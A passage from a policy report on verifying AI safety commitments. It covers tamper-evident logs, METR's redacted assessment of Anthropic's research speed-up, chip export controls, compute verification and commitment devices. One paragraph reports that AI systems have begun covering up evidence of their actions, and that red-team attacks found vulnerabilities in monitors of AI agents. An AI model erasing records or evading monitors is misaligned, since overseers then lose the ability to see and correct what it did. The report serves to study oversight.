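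Browser makers punish certificate authorities for misconduct that the logs reveal. In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it hadn't requested. Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities in the world, had issued it. Symantec called it a test, dismissed some employees and reported 23 such certificates. Google soon found more, and a further search by Symantec raised the total to over 2,600, most of them for domains that nobody had registered. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found other suspicious Symantec certificates in the logs. Google concluded that Symantec had supervised its partners badly, and Chrome phased out trust in Symantec's certificates by October 2018. Other browser makers did much the same. Symantec sold its certificate business in 2017 for about $950 million and a stake in the buyer.

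The logs provided detection but relied on a few companies that control access to the web for penalties and coverage. Those companies aren't neutral, since Google also issues certificates. They were also slower to punish a large offender. DigiNotar lost the browsers' trust within days and went bankrupt within a month. Symantec had issued about 30% of valid certificates in 2015, and cutting it off suddenly would have broken a large part of the web, so the browsers gave it more than a year before removing their trust completely.

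### What a log can't show

A tamper-evident log doesn't show events that nobody recorded. This is a small problem for web certificates, because browsers reject a certificate without a timestamp from a log, which makes an unlogged certificate useless. But an AI training run works just as well unlogged, so a log of training runs would need some other test of completeness, such as a comparison with the electricity a data centre used or with records that the chips produce themselves.

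Entries can also be false from the start. If Gujarat's auditors had used a Merkle tree, it would have preserved their invented readings perfectly.

A dishonest operator might keep two logs, giving the regulator the root of one and an outside evaluator the root of the other. Both logs would pass every check described above. The regulator and the evaluator could detect this only by comparing roots, so the operator should have to publish each root where everyone can see it.

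Finally, somebody has to read the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them until September 2025, even though it offers its customers alerts for this problem. It found no sign that anybody had misused them.

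An AI system that misbehaves might also alter the record of what it did. An October 2026 post in *Updates*, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, warns that AI systems have started to cover up evidence and that companies should protect monitoring tools like other critical security systems. Monitoring is also unreliable. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October also found a number of vulnerabilities. Keeping a log outside an agent's reach would make it much harder for the agent to erase evidence, but it wouldn't help with actions the monitor missed.

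Logs could still be useful for safety tests. Suppose a developer logs each test result the day it comes in and publishes the root hash. Outsiders learn nothing about the results, but an evaluator who sees the entries a year later can check that the developer hasn't altered or backdated any of them. Some results are easy to guess, so an outsider who obtained an entry's hash could compare it with the hashes of "passed" and "failed". The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

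### What evaluators may see inside an AI company

Outside evaluators have usually had far less access than a company's own staff. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 remotely over ten working days with five sets of tasks, and published its evaluation in September 2026. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The evaluation wasn't meant to check whether Anthropic was complying with its own policy.

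Embedded evaluators are supposed to see much more. Under Amodei's September pledge, they are to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's training process and its finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to get employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face and others.

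Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Evaluators are therefore meant to examine the evidence privately, then share their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. Anthropic can remove any non-public information from METR's reports, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material.

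### How fast is Anthropic moving?

The most important test of this arrangement so far concerned the speed of Anthropic's own progress. The company had already published some measures. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from mid-2026, a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, a figure that the company says overstates the real gain. Tom's Hardware lists others:

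- Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted.
- It succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified programming tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.
- In a test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026.

No outsider had audited these numbers. They also measure what AI does inside the company, not how quickly its models improve. Engineers can write eight times as much code and still spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

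METR tried to measure the improvement itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one scale. These are METR's estimates of the recent rate of progress, compared with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025:

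| Estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to standard tests than its rivals' models. METR also guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors helped start it in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. Much of the evidence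 comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

Access to internal models changed the result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate of 1.7 rose to 1.9 once it included recent internal models, and that someone who saw only public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

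But the public can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding too. METR was able to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

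METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

### Just under the limit

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said in its public risk report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The number matters because Anthropic's policy attaches stricter promises to models that have probably doubled the pace of AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version that one key indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been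 more informative than "less than two".

Gujarat's auditors also tended to report readings just below the limit, which shows why a company shouldn't be the only one to measure how close it is to a threshold that would delay it or cost it money. A single estimate can't reveal such a pattern, and Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models it covered was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and thought Anthropic had apparently crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

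Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. News of faster progress might please investors but could also bring stricter safeguards or regulation, so it is hard to guess which way a company's own figures will be wrong.

### Confidentiality and public proof

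In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written before METR's report appeared, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, because the science of AI risk is too immature for a simple pass or fail. There is no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't repeat a reading the way Gujarat's engineers did. Published evidence lets outside scientists judge for themselves and makes lenient or incompetent evaluators easier to spot. It also lets companies learn about each other's safety methods, which Cotra says are legally and socially difficult to share in private.

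However, companies have real reasons for secrecy. If a report explained which training methods had doubled Anthropic's pace, rivals could copy them and the race would speed up. Each outside group that holds secrets is also another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, including through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treats both incidents as near misses.

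These reasons apply most strongly to methods and least strongly to results. Rivals deciding whether to slow down need to know how fast Anthropic is moving, and they can learn that without learning its methods. In METR's report, methods and results were hard to separate, since some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing the redacted material.

Several arrangements could narrow the gap. A second evaluator could read the same confidential evidence and publish whether it agreed. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. METR could publish a hash of the unredacted report today. Once the secrets were out of date, Anthropic could release the full text, and anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it.

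### Who can dismiss the auditor?

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it takes no payment from the companies it assesses. It runs on donations, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it can't do this work without the access and free use of models that companies give it.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | METR at Anthropic |
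|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | METR's donors |
| Who can end the arrangement | The plant | The organisers | Anthropic |
| Who repeats the work | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | Nobody announced so far |
| Who acts on a bad result | The regulator, if it believes the report | The regulator | Anthropic |

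*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The essay also quotes METR's admission that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

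METR depends on AI companies for access, but its record suggests that keeping that access isn't its only concern. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, and Anthropic invited METR back. But METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the need to stay on good terms with the companies influenced some of its choices.

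Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors leaves out that an American bank can't send its supervisors away. Even this protection hasn't always kept them independent. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks they watched, and one recalled seeing signs of capture within three weeks of starting. Embedded evaluators share offices and lunches with the people they assess, so rotating them regularly would probably help.

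Gujarat's reform would be difficult to copy in full. Random assignment needs a pool of qualified evaluators, and few groups can assess a frontier model. The White House Accord could enlarge the pool, since six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, but each will choose its own. It would be closer to Gujarat's reform if all the developers paid into a fund and a government agency assigned the evaluators. That would also prevent a developer from removing a critical evaluator simply by withdrawing the evaluator's badge.

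## Controls on computing hardware

Training a frontier AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which very few firms can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names five companies on which nearly the whole supply depends. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that goes with them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits. Rules that bind these five companies therefore reach almost every AI developer in the world. Inspectors can also count chips, and large numbers of chips need buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that satellites can photograph.

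### The arithmetic of a training run

A common estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is 6 × *N* × *D*. *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training process works out how to correct it. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives

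6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Researchers often use Nvidia's H100 chip as a unit of compute. It can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones in a real training run. One chip therefore performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ useful operations in 90 days, so training the example model in that time would take about 39,000 chips. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If all of it could work on one model, the same training would take a little over two days.

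Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 3% of the total in the example.

### From reporting rules to locks on chips

Reporting thresholds are already law, and the example model exceeds both the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the EU threshold. Both laws rely on developers to count their operations honestly. President Biden ordered developers to make similar reports to the federal government in 2023, but Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

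Export controls, which are also in force, require a company to get a government licence before it ships advanced chips to certain countries. But a customer in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet, so for the controls to work, someone also has to check who is using the chips.

American rules began to require such checks on a large scale only on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's requirement for "robust due diligence" on customers, including their indirect owners. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" compute as 12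 million units of "total processing performance", counted across all data centres linked to work as one.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* cites a White House estimate that 26.9 million of these units equal roughly 1,700 advanced chips, so 12 million is about 760. At the H100's speed, 760 chips would need a year to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than twelve years to train the example model. The limit is strict for a single operator, but a customer could stay below it by renting from several unrelated operators. In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed that American cloud companies verify all their foreign customers and report large training runs. The department hadn't finished that rule when the administration changed a year later.

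Location verification now exists as optional software. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could confirm this way that a chip hasn't moved to Shanghai, but it couldn't rule out someone in Shanghai using the chip remotely. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could show roughly where its chips were, for customers who chose to install it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop the diversion of chips to China, was still going through Congress in April.

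Metering is the strictest of these controls. A chip would count its own operations and slow down or stop unless it received a new signed licence. A licence for 10²¹ operations, for example, would keep one H100 training for about a month. By refusing to renew it, a regulator could prevent defection rather than punish it later. Some of the parts exist, and the H100 already supports confidential computing, which lets two parties run a calculation on data that neither reveals to the other. But renewable licences for AI chips exist mainly as published designs. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect any new feature inside the chip to take several years, because manufacturers must produce the new chips and then sell enough of them to matter. A determined attacker can defeat hardware security, so a lock on a chip makes a rule harder to break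 but can't guarantee compliance.

### Checking an international limit

Harack and colleagues ask whether rival states could verify each other's compliance with rules on AI training in data centres. They conclude that this isn't possible today but could be after about five years of serious effort. They assume that algorithms will improve quickly, that developers will be able to train across many small sites, and that armies will use AI for secret work. Put together with later proposals, their scheme would work roughly like this:

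1. Each country declares its AI chips and where they are.
2. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and compare the totals with chipmakers' production and sales records.
3. Devices in the network cables store a hash of the data that passes between chips, as in a tamper-evident log.
4. Before a large training run, the developer submits a training plan, which contains the data, the algorithm and the settings. If the plan complies, the developer receives a licence that unlocks the chips.
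5. During the run, the developer saves snapshots of the model. Inspectors choose some at random, repeat the training from each one to the next, and see whether they get the same result.

The devices in step 3 sit outside the AI chips, and Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might produce them within several months. The devices can also use older, simpler technology that both sides can inspect. Nobody can fully check a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a state that relied on controls inside a rival's chips would have to worry about hidden back doors.

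Repeating part of the training takes much less computing than repeating all of it. Suppose the developer saves 1,000 snapshots and falsifies 5% of the stretches between them. If inspectors repeat 30 stretches at random, or 3% of the work, they have a 79% chance of catching at least one falsified stretch. For the example model, that check would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the whole pretraining of DeepSeek-V3. Repeated runs also differ slightly because of hardware noise, so the two sides would have to agree on how large a difference to allow.

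The training plan and the snapshots are the secrets states least want to reveal. Harack and colleagues therefore propose running the checks automatically in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard, and releasing only the verdict. They would use people sparingly, because inspectors can't be made to forget what they have seen. In an extreme case, they suggest, an assessor who had seen very sensitive material might have to live and work in an isolated facility for years.

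An accurate record of one run doesn't rule out another run on the same chips, so inspectors have to account for all the computing time at a site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, calls for continuous checks on total chip use at declared sites. Operators would have to switch off chips if inspectors couldn't be sure what they were doing. The draft would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. Monitoring would start at 10²² operations or at groups of 16 H100s, which could perform 10²² operations in 18 days.

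### Finding the chips nobody declared

Inspectors also have to find sites that a country has left off its list. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the hardest part, and the first to fail as the limit gets lower. The table combines their description of sites of different sizes with the speed assumed above:

| Hidden H100s | What outsiders might notice | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for the example model |
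|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts of power and a very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 35 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts and an array of cooling towers | 3 days | 29 days | 11 months |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 9½ months | 9½ years |
| 100 | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 9½ months | 8 years | 95 years |

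Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one open study, in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They add that intelligence agencies may do better, but that a country trying to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed.

Electricity records can help inspectors find large data centres. By a 2023 estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to look at each one. They would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, which draw power just as steadily. A cluster of 100 chips would be much harder to find, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power.

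Whistleblowers could reveal what the instruments miss, but a small site employs few people who could talk. Harack and colleagues think evidence from staff is too unreliable to support an agreement without other checks.

Sales records give a rough limit on how many chips could be missing. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but has identified the buildings that house them for only about 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a thorough search would still leave about a million chips without a known owner, enough to train 26 models like the example at once. Those chips are very unlikely to all be in one place.

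*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a developer could also do forbidden experiments on a small secret cluster, then use what it learned in a large training run at a monitored site. To catch this, inspectors would have to review the training methods at monitored sites for unexplained advances, as well as check the amount of compute.

### Export controls on China

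The United States has controlled chip exports to China since 2022, so there is already some evidence of how well a limit on hardware holds. Its rules have changed often:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences become compulsory for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Limits tighten after Nvidia designs chips that stay just inside the old ones |
| December 2024 | Controls extend to fast memory and more equipment |
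| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with licensing for most of the world |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration blocks the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | The government allows H20 sales again in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | It allows sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25% |
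| November 2026 | New licences cover remote access and five more countries, and the Diffusion Rule formally ends |

Some of these changes closed loopholes in the previous rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the 2023 rules this way, and Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) covers more such changes from around the change of president. By contrast, in the reversals of 2025 the government itself loosened the limits. The Diffusion Rule's control on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, is also gone.

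The US government took eighteen months to replace the Diffusion Rule. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to overseas data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). The November rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. It exempts American companies' data centres in those countries, as well as systems that online retailers and social media companies use. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to judge the rule's results.

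### How many chips get through

Smugglers don't publish accounts, so researchers have to infer the total:

| Source | Period | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median 140,000 | A probability model that extrapolates from known cases |
| Epoch AI, on smuggling | To the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 | Indictments and press investigations, with an allowance for undetected cases |
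| Epoch AI, on trade | 2024 and 2025 | Over $3 billion of chips through Malaysia | A comparison of two countries' trade records |

The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the compute China added for training in 2024, with a median of 10%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts them at about a third of China's total compute. The lower end of its range is based on known cases, which alone account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The median would be enough to train 17 models like the example at once.

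Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* adds evidence from trade statistics, which doesn't depend on catching smugglers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade figures seldom match exactly, partly because they treat goods in transit differently, but this gap is large and fits other reports. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, also found restricted chips reaching China through South-East Asia and through purchases by universities.

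Chip smuggling is hard to deter because it pays well and is difficult to detect. Once a chip leaves the factory, the manufacturer usually cannot independently tell where it is. The risk falls mostly on small intermediaries that can close and reopen under another name. Location checks would raise the chance of detection.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

China has less compute than it would like. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates its supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about 14% of the world total, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips,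 not money.

Yet the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones. DeepSeek-V3, which critics of the controls often cite, performed well although its developer used only about 2,000 chips. Those chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 limits, so the case is better evidence of that loophole than of what Chinese developers could do without American hardware. Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by training a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation that export controls on chips don't stop.

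*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports CNBC's suggestion that scarcer Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap between US and Chinese models through 2027. The article says Chinese analysts accepted that the new rule might restrict access to computing power, but thought demand for cheap AI services could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Chatham House also argues that the controls alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI.

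These views are compatible. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers without stopping them, and the gap would presumably be wider if nobody had smuggled or rented chips. The limits on memory and manufacturing equipment may last longest, because the machinery for making chips is harder to smuggle than the chips themselves.

Unlike the other tools, export controls restrain one competitor and leave the rest free. Amodei wants to keep them so that authoritarian states don't build powerful AI first, and a longer lead might also make it easier for American companies to slow down. But the controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain. If it succeeds, a later treaty could no longer rely on five companies, all outside China.

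### Why a fixed limit wears out

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as developers find better algorithms and, above all, better data. The example model needs 12 times as much compute as a 10²⁵ threshold allows. If requirements fall by a factor *r* each year, an equally capable model will fit under the threshold after log 12 ÷ log *r* years. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess for *r* is 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

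| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Time until the example fits under 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Epoch AI, low end | 3.6 years |
| 3 times | *The Price of Progress* | 2.3 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 13 months |
| 50 times | Epoch AI, high end | 8 months |
| 60 times | MIRI | 7 months |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) bases its lower figure on the falling price of using open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, gives the highest figure. It tracks the model that used the least compute to reach each level of ability. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used.

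Governments could lower the threshold every year, but they would then need to find ever smaller sites. Ho's best guess is that 1,000 hidden chips could train an equivalent of the example model within ten months if training started 13 months from now. A year after that, 100 chips in a container could do it.

Developers can also spread a training run across many sites. The 39,000 chips in the example could be split among 39 inconspicuous buildings, with 1,000 in each. These sites would have to exchange updates over ordinary networks, which used to slow training badly, but newer methods need far less communication. To address this, the November export rule counts linked data centres together, which works only if the authorities know about the links.

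Much recent progress has come after pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. The 6 × *N* × *D* estimate covers only pretraining, so a rule based on it misses later training, as a limit on pretraining loss does. SB 53 counts later training too, and the draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for it. Neither covers the ability a model gains when its user lets it work longer on a problem.

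Adding a lock to new chips doesn't affect the chips already in use. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the world's stock grows equally fast, today's chips will make up only 16% of it in two years. But they will still work as well as they do now, and they will be able to do more as training comes to need less computing power.

### Who holds the switch

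Chip controls rely on governments that also want the chips sold. Nvidia strongly opposed the Diffusion Rule. Since 2025 the US government has taken a share of the revenue from some sales to China, so it gains directly from approving them. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, on a trade blacklist, but that the Commerce Department had not done so. American officials are examining whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, though the company says it complies with the law.

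The Commerce Department's export office, BIS (2026), stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new export rule and directed its release. A control is not durable if its strength depends on which department is winning an argument.

Stronger controls on chips would also give more power to whoever operates the controls. A government that can refuse to renew a chip's licence can stop a dangerous training run, but it can also shut down a critic's company or cripple another country's hospitals and banks in a trade dispute. Harack and colleagues therefore treat the location of the licensing system as a political question. Two governments could each hold a key, so that neither could unlock the chips alone, but then either could block the other's legitimate work.

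In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, citing calls in the United States for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches, and argued that building them in would be dangerous. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, which the United States had only just agreed to let Nvidia sell to them again.

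## Pledges, bonds and locks that bind in advance

A competitor can sometimes gain by removing some of its own options. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises to keep quiet, but the kidnapper can't believe him because he would have no reason to keep the promise once he was free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him, or to do something of that kind in front of him. The victim then has a reason to keep quiet, so the kidnapper may free him instead of killing him.

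This works only if the other side knows about the commitment, has no reason to doubt it, and acts differently because of it. In the five-firm trap, a firm that publicly locks itself into the safety step gives its rivals no reason to follow, because skipping is better for them whatever the firm does. They all skip, and the firm ends at −8. Promising to comply on condition that the others do gives them more reason to join.

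Some commitment devices make defection impossible, such as a safe that opens only with somebody else's key. Others make it costly, such as a deposit that the party loses if it defects. A deposit may no longer deter defection if the gain from defecting grows. A lock doesn't have that weakness, but it is harder to undo if the rule turns out to be a mistake.

### Pledges that wait for others

Suppose each of the five firms can sign a pledge to take the safety step once all five have signed. Until then, they all skip it.

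| | The other four sign | At least one other firm doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 | −6 |
| Refuse | −6 | −6 |

Signing never leaves a firm worse off, so no firm has to fear restraining itself alone. In an assurance game, that is enough to make the pledge hold, because a firm that skips alone once it is in force gets −1 instead of 0. In the true trap, that firm gets 2, so every signatory gains by cheating as soon as the pledge takes effect.

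The number of signatures required also matters. If four were enough, each firm would prefer to be the one left out, because it would get 2 while the members would get −2 each. Requiring all five prevents this but gives every firm a veto.

American states are using such a pledge to try to change how the country elects presidents. Most states give all their electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state. Members of the National Popular Vote compact promise to give theirs to the winner of the nationwide vote, but only once states with 270 of the 538 votes have joined. Without that condition, a state might give its votes to a candidate its own voters had rejected while other states kept awarding theirs to their own winners. Virginia joined in April 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort*). According to National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48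 Electoral Votes*, 19 jurisdictions with 222 votes have now enacted the compact. Maryland was the first, in 2007, and in the 19 years since, its pledge has neither harmed it nor taken effect. The Democratic candidate won all 19 jurisdictions in 2024, and the missing 48 votes will probably have to come from more divided states.

A state whose voters backed the loser of the national popular vote might want to withdraw from the compact after the election but before the electors vote. To prevent this, the compact delays any withdrawal made in the last six months of a presidential term until the next term begins. No court has yet decided whether a state legislature can ignore that clause.

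A plain conditional pledge can also fail because people expect it to fail, since signing a failed pledge brings them nothing. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called the dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor promises to pay everyone who signs if too few others do. If the sponsor offers each firm 1, a firm that signs gets −5 instead of −6 when the pledge fails, and 0 instead of −6 when its signature completes the pledge. Signing is now better whatever the others do, so all five sign and the sponsor pays nothing. In laboratory crowdfunding experiments by Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas (2021), such bonuses raised the rate of successful campaigns by 50% or more. However, the bonus does nothing to stop a signatory from cheating later.

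### Money a company can lose

A bond can reduce that temptation. If inspectors catch a quarter of cheats, each firm in the trap must put up at least 8, the same as the fine in the original example. Unlike a fine, a bond is paid in advance, so the firm can't avoid paying by spending the money, hiding it or going bankrupt. A pledge and a bond also work well together, because the organiser can return every deposit if too few firms join.

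American coal companies have had to post bonds under a federal law since 1977:

1. Before mining begins, the regulator estimates what it would cost to restore the land if the company didn't.
2. The company deposits cash or other assets worth that much, or pays an insurer to guarantee the sum.
3. When the company has refilled and reshaped the land, the regulator can release up to 60% of the bond.
4. The rest follows in stages. The company gets the last part only after it has kept the new plants growing for at least five years, or ten in dry regions.
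5. If the company abandons the mine, the regulator takes the money and does the work.

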